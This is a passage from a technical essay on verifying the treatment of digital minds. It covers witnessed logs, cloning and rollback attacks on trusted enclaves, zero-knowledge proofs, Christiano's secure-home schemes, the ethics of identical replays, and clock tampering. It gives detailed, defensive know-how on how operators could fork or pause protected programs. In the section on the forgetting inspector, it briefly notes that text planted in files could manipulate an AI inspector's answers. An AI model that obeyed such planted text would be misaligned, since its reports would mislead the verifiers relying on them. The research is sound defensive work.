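2. It writes and signs an entry that includes a fresh random number, and sends it to the keeper.
3. The keeper adds the entry to the tree and collects the witnesses' signatures on the new root.
4. The keeper sends back an inclusion proof and the signed root, which together make up the receipt.
5. The program checks the proof and the quorum, then continues.

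Without the random number, an operator could restore an old state, supply the same inputs as before and answer the resulting entry with the old receipt. The number has to come from the chip, because a number drawn from the mind's saved state would be the same each time that state was restored. The witnesses' public keys must be part of the program the chip measures. If they were in a settings file, the operator could replace them with its own keys and issue its own receipts.

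The operator must also be unable to remove the check. Remote attestation can show that the program contains it, if the verifier trusts the chip. Christiano would instead use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that scrambles a program so that people can run it but cannot read or alter its workings. He estimates that obfuscation currently slows a program by a factor of around ten billion. He would not be surprised if clever combinations of methods eventually reduced that factor to two, but he also finds ten or ten thousand quite plausible. With either method, the check protects only copies inside the protected program. Christiano's plan includes destroying any unprotected copies, but he writes only that he would "hopefully" manage this.

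Certificate Transparency also has a quicker receipt, a signed promise to add the certificate to the log later. Browsers can proceed without waiting, and anyone who holds the promise can prove misconduct if the certificate never appears. This would work badly for a digital mind, because the promise would be stored on the operator's own hardware, where the operator could erase it. Filippo Valsorda, who works on transparency logs, writes that clients of newer logs check inclusion proofs instead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises the related objection that a receipt signed by a company selling access to AI models is only a statement by the party under suspicion. A receipt for a digital mind therefore needs signatures from witnesses that the operator does not control.

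The rule also gives other people the power to stop a mind. If seven of ten witnesses must sign, every mind that relies on them would pause when four went offline. An attacker could cause the same pauses by flooding the network. A one-hour grace period would prevent this, but an operator could then avoid logging for an hour whenever it liked by unplugging the network cable. Adding witnesses in different countries makes a general outage less likely but slows receipts.

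### What the receipts cost in time

A mind that runs at 1,000 times real speed lives through one simulated second in each millisecond of clock time. If the program requests a receipt every simulated second and each receipt takes a millisecond to arrive, the program will spend half its time waiting. The mind would not notice the waits, but the operator would lose half the machine's output.

To reduce the loss, the program can run for longer between receipts. If the gap between them is g simulated seconds, the speed ratio is r and the round trip takes d seconds, the share of clock time lost is

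d / (d + g/r)

The table shows the gap that would keep the loss to 1%.

| Speed ratio | Gap with a 1-millisecond round trip | Gap with a 100-millisecond round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 simulated seconds | 10 simulated seconds |
| 100 | 10 simulated seconds | 17 simulated minutes |
| 1,000 | 99 simulated seconds | 2 hours 45 minutes, simulated |

A millisecond is enough only for witnesses within about 100 kilometres, because light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Witnesses on several continents would be more independent, but a realistic round trip to them takes 100 milliseconds.

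During each gap, the operator can run the mind without leaving a trace. It can save the state just after a receipt, run the mind up to the next one, then start again from the saved state with different inputs. It then submits one run to the log and deletes the rest. Christiano describes an attacker who tries a billion different inputs on a snapshot of him to find one that gets the response the attacker wants. With a gap of 99 seconds, an interrogator could ask a question, hear the answer and try again. The gap limits the length of each hidden run but not the number of runs, and a million runs of 99 seconds add up to just over three years of experience.

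The program could shorten the gap by running while it waits for a receipt. It would send an entry, start on the next stretch, and stop at the end of that stretch only if the receipt had not arrived. At 1,000 times real speed with a 100-millisecond round trip, the stretches could then be as short as 100 simulated seconds with almost no time lost. The mind could run at most two stretches past its last receipt, or 200 seconds instead of nearly three hours.

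The program could also hold back everything the mind says or does until the receipt arrives. An interrogator would then learn nothing from the discarded runs, which would remove most of the commercial reason for them. Holding back output would not protect the mind from someone who wanted it to suffer, since it would suffer whether or not any output left the machine. Christiano's design is stricter, because his trusted device has to approve every input. A device in the same building could answer far more quickly than distant witnesses and cover the gaps between their receipts.

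The log itself could handle the volume of entries. A mind running in real time and reporting every ten seconds would write 8,640 entries a day, which would take up less than 2 megabytes. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries per second on a single processor core, enough for 17,500 such minds. It added entries six times as fast when other hardware computed the signatures.

### Opening a sample of the records

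A verifier does not need to read every entry. For each one, the keeper can give out a commitment, which is a hash of the entry together with a secret random number. The commitment fixes the entry's content without revealing it. The random number is needed because many of the fields have few possible values. Without it, someone who knew the other fields could hash the entry with each of the seven event types and see which hash matched.

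*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on AI agreements between rival states, describes how a verifier could use such commitments. Devices on the data centre's network cables hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the data centre's owner keeps the original data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to load the matching data into a sealed set of computers on its own premises. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and check for violations of the agreement. At least three separate systems do this work, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and nothing leaves the sealed set unless their answers agree. The owner fails the challenge if it doesn't produce the data or if the data has the wrong hash.

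The same arrangement could check a digital mind's inputs and states. It would let the verifier recheck old records with better software, so an operator would have to deceive future inspectors as well as present ones. The operator would also have to keep the inputs and enough saved states to rerun any stretch the verifier might choose. An accidental error, such as a flipped bit in memory, can look the same as fraud. The draft recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

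Checking an hour of a digital mind's life by rerunning the computation would mean putting the mind through that hour again on the sealed computers, a problem the draft has no reason to consider. If two runs contain twice as much experience as one, as Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose, then rerunning 1% of a mind's life adds 1% to its total experience. An auditor who suspected torture and reran the computation to check would, if the suspicion was right, torture the mind a second time. It would be better to rerun the mind only when checking the log's entries, device signatures and inputs is not enough.

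### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an operator could prove that the log shows no more than ten running instances of any mind, without revealing whose minds they are or where they run. Proofs about the log need much less computation than proofs about the minds, because the log entries are small.

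In the proof system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the main part of the proof takes 2.8 microseconds for each basic step of a hash function called BLAKE3. A 200-byte entry needs four such steps, plus about one for its share of the tree. At that rate, proving the hashing in a log of a million such entries would take roughly 14 seconds. The other parts of the proof would add to this time, as would hiding the entries, which Sable does not yet do.

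A proof that the approved program really computed each new state would cost far more. Work on language models gives the best indication of how much. Solberg compares Sable with two earlier systems, zkLLM and FlashProve, the latter from the AI company Anthropic. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

| System | Work proved on one GPU | Time | Hides the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2,048 tokens, model with 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Yes |
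| FlashProve | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens, checking one new token for each | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, model with 32.5 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | No |

The GPUs differed, so the times are not directly comparable. Sable's proof cost 6.4 cents at public prices and took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covered. The proof was 135 megabytes, and a single processor core checked it in 19 seconds. Song cites a proving time for FlashProve of 71 to 93 times what the model needs to read the prompt. *Maverick* (2026) cites 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify it.

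If Sable's ratio applied to an emulation, proving every step of a real-time mind would take 41 to 50 machines as powerful as the one that ran it. Proving a random 1% of its life would take about half the capacity of one such machine. An emulation's arithmetic may be easier or harder to prove than a language model's, so these numbers show only the scale of the problem.

Sable and FlashProve also produce proofs for a modified version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary chips round fractions in ways that are hard to reproduce exactly. In one of Solberg's tests, Sable's whole-number model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The operator of an emulation would have to run the whole-number version from the beginning, and someone would have to decide whether that version was still the same person.

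Song's system avoids this by checking random pieces of the original computation, allowing for rounding differences. By default, it may accept a response even if just under half the computation is wrong. That is strict enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it could miss extensive edits to a digital mind. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

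A zero-knowledge proof would keep an auditor from seeing the mind, but producing the proof might still involve running the mind again. Sable's prover saves memory by recomputing parts of the model instead of storing every intermediate value. If a prover did this for an emulation, the recomputation might count as another run. Whether it would is as uncertain as the other questions about duplicates.

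### The inspector that forgets

Some questions are too vague to settle with a mathematical proof. For example, whether an operator is running a mind against its will depends on what the mind wants and what the operator has told it. The digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman propose could look into such questions, report its findings and then forget what it saw. They suggest making its source code open so that everyone can check how it works.

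Researchers have tried simple versions with existing AI. *A system overview* describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a thousand questions could reveal no more than 250 bytes about a mind whose state fills 10 petabytes. But a single answer could reveal whether a person opposes the government, so the parties would also need to agree on the questions and record each one in the log.

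It is hard to verify that the inspector has forgotten what it saw. If the inspector is a digital mind, discarding its memories means rolling it back or deleting it, and whoever runs it could secretly keep a copy that remembers everything. The safest place for the inspector is therefore inside the operator's own building, on a sealed machine that can send out only the answer. Any surviving copy would then be held by the operator, who already has the data. Keeping the inspector there makes it easier for the operator to tamper with it, so the verifier would need separate machines that it trusted, as in the sampled audits. The operator might also plant text in the files to manipulate the inspector's answer. Agentic Witnessing acknowledges this danger.

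A capable inspector might deserve protection too. It could spend its whole working life looking at cruelty and remember none of it, like Emma, who always believed she had just come back from a holiday. So the log should also include the inspector's own starts, copies and rollbacks.

### A map of every copy

A complete log that anyone could read would be dangerous. A thief could use the device field to find out which machine held a copy of a valuable mind. Someone who wanted to destroy a mind could use the parent field, which connects each mind to its copies, to find every copy. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used the country's careful population registers to find Jews, and in 1943 members of the Dutch resistance attacked the registry in Amsterdam to destroy its records. A register of digital minds would be even more useful to a persecutor, who might be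 able to reach everyone on it through a network.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that in a mostly digital society, a security breach could lead to mass murder or the alteration of people's minds. An attacker who killed a human population would destroy the country's economy, but one who replaced a digital population could leave the hardware intact and take over its output. They also note that a state's wealth might be mostly the knowledge in a set of copied minds, which could be stolen in a single theft.

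Much of the danger comes from storing readable entries in one place. Witnesses need only roots and consistency proofs, not the entries, and outsiders can use commitments instead. If each operator keeps its own entries and opens them only when challenged, a thief who breaks in learns little more than the operator's own records would have revealed. An operator could still destroy its entries, and although the failed challenge would expose this, the information would be lost. Encrypted backups elsewhere would prevent that loss, and several organisations could each hold part of the key so that none could read the backups alone. A government that could compel enough of those organisations could still read every backed-up entry, including those from before it came to power.

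Commitments hide the content of entries but not how many there are. If every mind reports once every ten seconds, a log that grows by 100 entries per second covers about 1,000 minds. A sudden drop in that rate might reveal that an operator had paused or lost many of them. The keeper could hide this by adding dummy entries at a steady rate, and authorised readers could later tell the dummy entries from the real ones.

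Encrypted messaging services already keep logs about individuals. They use Key Transparency to log their users' public keys, so that a service cannot secretly substitute its own key and read someone's messages. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes how such logs work and what security they provide. Users have a reason to look up their own keys, and a digital mind would have a similar reason to look up its own entries, which could show how many copies of it existed and how long it had been paused. The operator would have to pass on the answer, and could withhold it or send an old one. But a mind that could check signatures privately, as in the secure home Christiano imagines, would at least recognise a forgery.

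Keepers could also erase old entries to limit what a future thief might find. Crosby and Wallach's tree allows this under agreed rules, with a proof that nobody removed anything else. Financial records usually become less important after some years, but a stored mind can be started again at any time, so an entry that records a copy has to remain for as long as that copy might exist. The operator will find it difficult to show that the copy is gone.

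## Detecting copies, forks and rollbacks

### One state, two continuations

As long as a stored copy of a mind exists, the operator can use it to start a second continuation, and trusted hardware does not prevent this by itself. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *The Forking Way*, explain why with a protected program that saves its state to disk after every input. In the notation used earlier, the program C starts from state s0 and receives input x1, then x2:

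s1 = C(s0, x1)

s2 = C(s1, x2)

Suppose x1 tells a digital mind that its contract has ended, and x2 asks it to work for another month. In state s2, the mind has heard both. An operator who wants it to consider the request without the news can restart it from the stored s0 after it has reached s1, and give it only x2. Or the operator can start two instances from s0, and give x1 to one and x2 to the other. Both methods produce a mind in the state C(s0, x2), which knows about the request but not that its contract has ended. The first method is a rollback, and computer-security researchers call the second cloning.

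Encryption does not prevent a rollback. An enclave saves its state by "sealing" it, or encrypting it with a key that the chip derives from its own secret and the program's hash. The operator cannot read or alter the sealed data, but controls the disk and can give the enclave any earlier version. An old version still decrypts correctly, and the program cannot detect that a newer one exists.

Remote attestation does not expose a clone either, because the reports of two instances of the same program on the same machine contain the same measurement and describe the same machine. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel acknowledges SGX has no mechanism for telling such instances apart. The two instances also derive the same sealing key, so if one saves a secret it received from a verifier, the other can read it.

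Each instance could choose a random number when it starts and include that number in its reports, as in the log format suggested earlier. A verifier who received reports from both twins would then know there were two. But the operator can prevent the second twin from sending a report.

SGX blocks some kinds of copying. Nobody can copy a page of encrypted memory from one running enclave into another, and sealed state can be decrypted only on the machine that sealed it. An operator can therefore clone an enclave only from its saved state and only on the same machine. Restricting a digital mind to one machine would be unacceptable, because the mind would be lost if the processor broke. Some service would have to release the mind's key to a replacement machine, and it would first need to confirm that the original machine had stopped.

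### Seventy-two applications

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 applications built on SGX, including databases, password managers, blockchains and machine-learning systems. They found that 14 were open to cloning. Eleven of those had no protection against any kind of forking. The other three used monotonic counters, which prevented rollbacks but not clones.

A monotonic counter is a hardware counter that can only go up. The program raises the counter each time it saves its state, and stores the new value with the state. When it restarts, it compares the stored value with the counter. If the operator supplies a state marked 41 when the counter is at 42, the program does not continue.

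This check does not detect clones, because both can start from the latest state. Each loads state 42, confirms that the counter is also at 42, and keeps running. The comparison shows that a state was current when the program loaded it, but not how many instances loaded it.

One of the three applications, BI-SGX, lets researchers run computations on private biological data. Other researchers had already found that it was vulnerable to rollbacks and proposed adding a counter to prevent them. Briongos and Soriente (2023) showed in *No Forking Way* that cloning still worked against the version with the counter. They told the developers, who agreed to take cloning into account in later releases.

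Databases did worst in the study, with 64.3% vulnerable to cloning. An attacker who clones a database can show two users different versions of the same data. Similarly, the operator of a digital mind could show the verifier one copy while another worked elsewhere.

The count of 14 relies heavily on published designs because 58.3% of the applications had no complete open-source implementation. The study also counts an application as vulnerable only if an attacker could meaningfully exploit the clone. For a digital mind, the existence of a second instance may itself be the harm, and by that standard more of the 72 designs would fail.

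One blockchain system in the study, Proof of Luck, prevents clones by claiming every counter on the machine when it starts. A second instance cannot run because no counters are left. This also blocks any other program that needs a counter, but that might be acceptable on a machine that runs only one mind.

### Finding a twin through the cache

Briongos and Soriente also built a detector, CloneBuster, that needs no outside help. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the programs on a processor share. An enclave with CloneBuster fills a fixed part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long it takes to read the data back. A twin fills the same part and pushes the first enclave's data out, so the first enclave's next read has to go to the main memory, which takes noticeably longer.

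Briongos and colleagues measured CloneBuster's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of clones detected. A perfect detector scores 1. They report scores of up to 0.99 with a demanding program running in the background, and the best result in the 2023 tests was 0.999. CloneBuster slowed a set of cryptographic programs by just under 5% on average.

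CloneBuster can also allow a set number of instances and raise the alarm at the next one. In a cache with 16 places at each location, two enclaves that each fill nine will collide. If each fills six, a collision occurs only when a third enclave runs. This would suit a mind that had agreed to exactly two instances. Detection can become less reliable when more instances are allowed, and the score fell to 0.917 in one test that allowed four.

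CloneBuster's false alarms would be a serious problem for a digital mind, which would need guarding all the time. Briongos and Soriente intended it to guard short, critical stretches of a program. In one configuration, on an otherwise idle machine, a check took about 31 microseconds, and 0.3% of checks raised an alarm when there was no clone. If the checks ran continuously, they would produce about a hundred false alarms per second. The software would have to combine many checks before pausing the mind.

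CloneBuster also detects only clones that share a cache. The example emulation fills nearly 7,000 servers, so a clone of it would almost certainly run on other machines and go undetected. Briongos and Soriente say they designed CloneBuster for an attacker who has taken over the operating system, not for a malicious cloud provider. The enclave has to know the cache's layout, and a provider could lie about which processor the enclave is running on. The operator of a digital mind is in the same position as the provider.

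### Who keeps the count

A program has to consult a party outside its own machine to learn about a clone on another machine. Several systems provide such a party, and they differ mainly in whom the program has to trust.

| Defence | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Local counter | The program compares its saved state with a counter in its own machine | The counter is genuine, and no other instance loads the same state |
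| ROTE | A group of enclaves on different machines protects other programs against forking | A trusted administrator admits only one enclave from each machine when the group forms |
| Narrator | A similar group uses a blockchain to record which machines have joined | The blockchain gives every member the same record |
| Trusted third party | One outside organisation approves each step | The organisation is honest and always reachable |
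| Comparison by users | A fixed set of users compare what the program has told them | The users trust one another, and the set rarely changes |

ROTE and Narrator need a trusted party when they start because an attacker could clone the group itself and then fork any program that relied on it. Briongos and Soriente suggest that CloneBuster could replace the trusted party, since each new member only needs to check that no clone of it is running on its own machine. Local counters are often unavailable because SGX has no hardware counters in the cloud.

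A blockchain can help defend against forks by putting all events in a single order, but systems that use one can still be vulnerable. Wilde and colleagues studied 29 systems that combine blockchains with enclaves, and found new ways to fork three that were already in use: Ten, Phala and the Secret Network. In Phala, two instances could have the same code and the same address, so a user could not tell which of them had replied or whether the reply was out of date. They reported the problems to the developers of all three systems. They also point out that a program waiting for a blockchain to order its inputs can run no faster than the blockchain. Some systems avoid rollbacks by keeping no changing state, but a mind without a changing state could not remember anything.

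The witnessed log could serve as the third party for a digital mind, since the program stops if it does not get a receipt. The log would also need a rule that each entry can have only one successor unless the mind has permitted a fork. Two instances that started from the same state would name the same parent entry, and the second to report would get no receipt. Witnesses that check only the consistency of the tree would not enforce this rule, because they would sign a root that included both entries. If they also checked the parent field, they could stop the second instance at its first report. Monitors reading the entries later would find the fork too, but by then the second instance might have been running for days.

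The log must also cover every input to the mind, because the operator could use any message it leaves out to make the twins diverge. A counting service cannot detect an instance that never contacts it, so a claim such as "at most two copies exist" is hard to prove.

### Moving a mind to another machine

Cloud companies often move a running virtual machine from one computer to another so that they can repair or update the first. This is called live migration, and a digital mind would need something like it to outlive its hardware. In Intel's TDX, it works roughly as follows:

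1. The source computer sends encrypted memory to the destination while the virtual machine keeps running, and sends pages again if they change.
2. The source stops the virtual machine and sends the rest of its working state.
3. The source and destination commit to the move, after which only the destination can run the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine resumes at the destination, and any remaining memory follows.

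Intel (2025) defines the commitment as the act that bars the source from running the machine and allows the destination to run it. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, also state that only one instance may run at any time. As specified, TDX therefore guarantees a single running copy, although both computers hold much of the state during the move. The migrated machine plays no active part in the move and receives no direct indication of it, so a digital mind running in it could not report the move.

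The guarantee does not cover saved snapshots. Both computers must be on during the move, and Intel's specification does not support storing an image for later because that would need further security measures. The specification mentions that a virtual machine could save and restore itself. A digital mind that wanted a backup in case of fire would have to do this, and would then need a counter or a log to prevent the operator from reusing the backup.

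Software flaws can also break the guarantee. Swidowski and colleagues at Google reviewed the migration feature with Intel in 2025 and found that a malicious host could make a protected machine open to debugging as it arrived, which exposed its entire memory. The host could then have built another machine from the same data. Intel has since fixed the flaw, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used it against its customers. Migration and one other new feature had added 34,862 lines of code to Intel's protected software. The review left out the migration service, which checks the destination and exchanges the keys, because it was not considered ready. A verifier that does not trust migration can check the attestation report and accept only machines with migration disabled.

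AMD's SEV-SNP leaves more to a separate program called a migration agent. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) explains that the agent can enforce any policy, because only the agent can decrypt the exported memory. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) notes that AMD's specification does not cover how the agent sends the machine's protected context to the destination. An agent that sent it to two destinations could create two running copies, so the guarantee that only one copy runs depends on the agent's code. Attestation reports include the agent's measurement (*One Glitch to Rule Them All*, 2021), so a verifier can insist on an agent it has audited.

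According to *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), AMD's earlier SEV design let a host save a snapshot of a virtual machine and load it again later, but the machine's owner could set a policy that forbade all exports. For a digital mind, someone other than the operator would have to set that policy.

These protections apply to one virtual machine at a time. An emulation spread over nearly 7,000 servers would have to move off all of them together. If half the servers committed to the move and the other half failed, the mind could not run in either place until the operator repaired it.

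### A home that the operator cannot enter

The first part of *Secure homes for digital people* does not rely on trusted hardware. Christiano imagines living in a virtual home where he controls everything he sees and feels. He decides how to hear visitors, can pause himself for as long as he likes, and has private storage that nobody can tamper with. If he visits somebody else's virtual world, he can retreat home at any time.

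To protect the home, he would obfuscate the program that runs it and him. The result is a controller that contains a secret key which nobody can extract. At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It checks its own signature on the encrypted state.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It applies the original program to the state and the new input.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, and releases it with any output.

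The operator stores the encrypted states and supplies the inputs, but cannot read or edit the mind. The operator can still run several copies, return to an old state or stop running the mind altogether.

Obfuscating a whole brain simulation would be far too slow, so Christiano suggests obfuscating only a small controller. The rest could run under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. He guesses this might eventually slow the simulation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A 100-fold slowdown would use up all the spare processing power of the example emulation's hardware, and a 1,000-fold slowdown would leave the mind running at a tenth of real-time speed. Encrypted data would also take up more memory.

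Alternatively, ordinary computers could run the simulation and prove to the controller that they had done it correctly. Christiano can imagine the computational overhead of this getting closer to a factor of two than a hundred. Solberg's Sable has a factor of 41 to 50, which is still far from two. A proof also does not hide the brain's state, so the simulation would need additional encryption. That encryption would not have to hide that the computers were simulating a brain, so it might require less computation.

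Even with good cryptography, an attacker could try trillions of inputs to find a bug in the home's software. They might also persuade the person to hand over their own code, especially if they could reset the person and try a new argument each time. Christiano considers denying himself the ability to inspect his own code.

### A signature for every input

The second part of the proposal tries to guarantee a single timeline. The simplest version uses a small trusted device with a secret key and a counter. When the operator supplies an input, the device signs it together with the counter's current value, then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts the input only if the signed value matches its current step. The device never signs two different inputs with the same value, so an operator who restores an old state cannot give that state a different input.

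This also avoids the weakness in the three SGX applications that relied on counters. Their counters let two instances start from the same state, whereas Christiano's controller checks every input, and two copies would have to share one sequence of signatures. To permit a fork, the person needs the public key of a second device and ties the new copy to it. The device's maker would ideally certify that key. If a device broke, nobody could give the person another input, so the design would also need a way to replace a device without leaving two working ones.

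The operator could still replay an old run exactly by restoring an old state and supplying the same inputs with their original signatures. The person would then live through the same hours again. In the logging design described earlier, a fresh random number from the chip prevents this. A controller made only of software lacks this protection because the operator can replay any random numbers it uses.

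Christiano also describes a version with much simpler devices. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. The secrets are the maker's signatures on the device's serial number followed by a 0 or a 1. The mind's state includes a list of 100 such devices, and each step works like this:

1. The operator supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the next step.
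2. The controller hashes these to get a string of 100 bits.
3. For each bit, the operator asks the corresponding device on the current list for its 0 secret or its 1 secret.
4. The controller checks all 100 signatures and then runs the step.

If the operator later restores the old state and tries a different input, the hash will almost certainly differ in at least one bit. The device for that bit has already revealed one secret and will not reveal the other. Choosing different devices for the next step would also change the hash.

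At one step per simulated hour, the scheme would use up 876,000 devices for each year of the mind's life. Its 100-bit hash is also short. If the operator can itself compute the hash, it could expect to find two inputs with the same hash after about 10^15 attempts, which a large company could afford. Using 256 devices per step would make this search impractical, but would use up more than 2 million devices a year.

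### The quantum version

Christiano's third version replaces the trusted device with a small quantum computer that the operator owns and nobody else has to trust. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and the scheme relies on this. The controller has a secret that the quantum computer holds in quantum form. Before each step, the controller instructs the quantum computer to change the secret irreversibly and prove that it has done so.

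The secret is based on 100 functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For each function, the quantum computer holds a superposition (a combined quantum state) of two numbers that give the same result. Measuring the superposition reveals one number and destroys the other, and finding both is provably hard. The quantum computer can use an operation called a Hadamard transform to prove that it holds the superposition without learning either number. The controller then sends encrypted instructions that turn the old secrets into new ones and asks for measurements to confirm the change.

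To allow a fork, the quantum computer would expand the 100 secrets to 400. The controller would use 200 of them to check the work and give 100 to each copy. Christiano thinks the general idea has at least an 85% chance of working, but says it still needs new ideas and expert analysis. Consulting a quantum computer before every new input could also cause long delays.

The scheme fails if an attacker can run the whole home on a quantum computer, because the attacker could then reverse every step. Christiano expects machines with quadrillions of quantum bits to exist eventually. The person could have the quantum computer regularly destroy and replace its secret to guard against someone reviving old snapshots.

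The protection begins only when the person sets up the secret. Anyone with an earlier copy could start many instances from it and set up a separate secret for each. The simpler versions have the same problem, which would be worst for a person scanned by force, since the captor would hold the original scan. Christiano sees no way to stop the owner of an ordinary computer from rewinding and rerunning a mind unless there is trusted hardware, a quantum secret or a trusted third party that signs every new input.

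He later commented that he expects trust and physical control, rather than cryptography, to solve the problem. He also thought that even a mature version of his scheme would probably be too slow for most digital minds. A verifier who shared this view would focus on who owns the machines and who can enter the building.

### Which copies should count

Whether an exact replay harms anyone depends on whether a second identical run adds anything to the first. Kent (2019) explores this in *Replication Ethics* with a thought experiment. Several 21-year-olds are dying, and researchers have just enough time to scan their brains. They can then emulate N different people once each, or emulate one of them, Alice, N times identically. All the lives would be equally good, and none would affect the outside world. If each life has value V and every run counts, both choices are worth NV, and the researchers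 should choose N Alices because copying one scan takes fewer resources than making many.

Kent finds this hard to accept. He uses "replication inferiority" for the view that N Alices are worth less than N different people, and "replication futility" for the stronger view that they are worth no more than one Alice. His main argument for futility is that if experience depends only on how a system processes information, it should not matter how many physical systems do the processing. It can even be hard to count the systems. For example, if somebody split every wire in a computer in two, it would be unclear whether the result was one computer or two.

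Bostrom and Shulman tentatively take the opposite view and count every independent run. A supporter could reply that some cases are clear even though others are not. For example, two data centres on different continents, with separate power supplies, are two systems by any ordinary standard.

Kent's example also involves only good lives. He says he would feel at best muted gratitude if somebody promised to repeat a happy year of his life exactly. It is much harder to be indifferent to the exact repetition of a year of torture. Replication futility implies that a torturer who runs the same year a thousand times does no more harm than one who runs it once. Many people would take this as a reason to reject replication futility.

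Kent also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that destroys a person and builds two duplicates. Parfit judged this about as good as ordinary survival, although he noted that the two lives together would be twice as long. Kent thinks this suggests that Parfit leaned towards futility in such cases, but points out that Parfit never explained why the extra years counted for so little.

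If a second identical life adds nothing, a life that differs only by one briefly discoloured pixel can hardly add much. The value of a copy would then depend on how similar it was to the original, and somebody would have to define similarity. Kent has no fully satisfactory answer, and warns that people could use a measure of similarity to dehumanise groups they dislike.

A log would be a poor measure of how similar two minds are, because it identifies states by their hashes, and two minds that differ very slightly would have hashes as different as those of unrelated minds. The log would at least show when their histories separated and how long each had run since then.

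Backups are easier to classify. The log should count them separately from running instances. Counting disks would not work, since a storage system might split a state into ten pieces, any seven of which could rebuild it. The operator would then have a complete copy even though no single disk held one.

Mirrored runs are a harder case. An operator might run the same emulation on two sets of machines so that it survives if one set fails, as some spacecraft do with their computers. This doubles the mind's experience, including any pain, if every run counts, but adds no experience if replication futility is true. Either way, switching off one of the two runs loses no memories as long as their states match.

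The log could let an operator declare such a pair, require both runs to receive the same inputs, and compare their state hashes at regular intervals. If the hashes differed, the log would record a fork. A single memory error could make them differ, even though the two minds would still be almost identical. The operator would have to choose between keeping both and overwriting one with the other's state. If the pair ran in real time and the log compared hashes once a minute, overwriting one straight away would erase at most about a minute of experience.

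## Measuring pauses and running speed

To work out how much experience an operator is producing, a verifier needs to know how many instances are running and how fast each one runs. The speed ratio introduced earlier, r = nδ/T, is simulated time (n steps of δ seconds each) divided by clock time T. To check it, the verifier needs a trustworthy step count and a trustworthy clock. The clock is much harder to get than the count when the operator owns the machine.

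### Counting steps

An attested program can count its own steps and write the total into each log entry. The step length δ has to be part of the program that the chip measures. If δ came from an unmeasured settings file, an operator could declare half a millisecond per step while the simulation advanced by a full millisecond, and the mind would appear to run at half its true speed.

The trusted device in *Secure homes for digital people* provides a second count, the number of inputs the mind has received. It keeps this count with a counter that Christiano included to prevent forks. Suppose the program stops after a thousand steps unless it receives a newly signed input. If the counter has gone up by 3,600, the example emulation has taken at most 3.6 million steps, so it has lived through at most an hour of simulated time.

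After a rollback, the step count understates how much a mind has experienced. If a mind runs from hour 0 to hour 10, returns to its state at hour 1 and then runs to hour 4, its step count equals four hours, but the operator has run thirteen hours of experience. The verifier should therefore add up the steps between neighbouring entries on every branch, not subtract the first count from the last.

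### Why protected code loses track of time

Processors contain a timestamp counter, which ticks at a fixed rate from startup. Programs in the first SGX enclaves had to get its value from the operating system, which could return a false one. Newer enclaves read the counter directly, but the operating system can still interrupt an enclave at any time, and it or the hypervisor can change the counter before the enclave resumes. An operator could freeze a mind for a week, set the counter to just after the freeze began, and then resume the mind.

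Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023), in *Triad*, explain that an enclave cannot measure how long such an interruption lasted. Intel has added a feature that runs some of the enclave's own code when it resumes, so the enclave can detect that it was interrupted. Interruptions can't be avoided altogether either. Fernandez and colleagues tuned a machine to reduce them, and the longest uninterrupted stretch they recorded was about 1.58 seconds.

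Confidential virtual machines have better clocks. Intel's TDX raises an error if the hypervisor has shifted the timestamp counter, and the SecureTSC feature of AMD's SEV-SNP keeps each virtual machine's counter rising steadily whatever the hypervisor does. However, a counter that starts with the machine cannot record time spent switched off. According to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, a host can save a protected virtual machine to disk and resume it later, so a long pause is a normal, supported operation.

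The operator can also interfere with the hardware that drives the clock. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the frequency of a quartz crystal by shining a laser on it. The crystal sits outside the main chip, and the attack leaves no digital trace. Nasrullah and Anwar propose a fixed-rate counter that every program can read and no software can change, with a separate processor to keep it in step with outside clocks. This design would protect against a dishonest hypervisor but not against a laser attack.

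An operator could run the chip's clock fast to make a fast mind look slower, or run it slow to hide a pause. If the clock counts 1 + e seconds for every true second, the program reports a mind running at speed r as running at r/(1 + e). Many servers have a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, whose owner can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. With the clock 32.5% fast, a mind running at 100 times real speed would appear to run at about 75 times.

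### Clocks that check one another

Triad is meant to solve the problem with three enclaves on separate machines, each keeping time with its own counter. After an interruption, an enclave treats its own time as unreliable and gets the time from one of the others. If an interruption hits all three at once, they get the time from an outside server that the attacker does not control. In one test, the average error of each clock was under half a millisecond, but the largest single error was 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues recommend using the clock only to order events that are at least tens of milliseconds apart.

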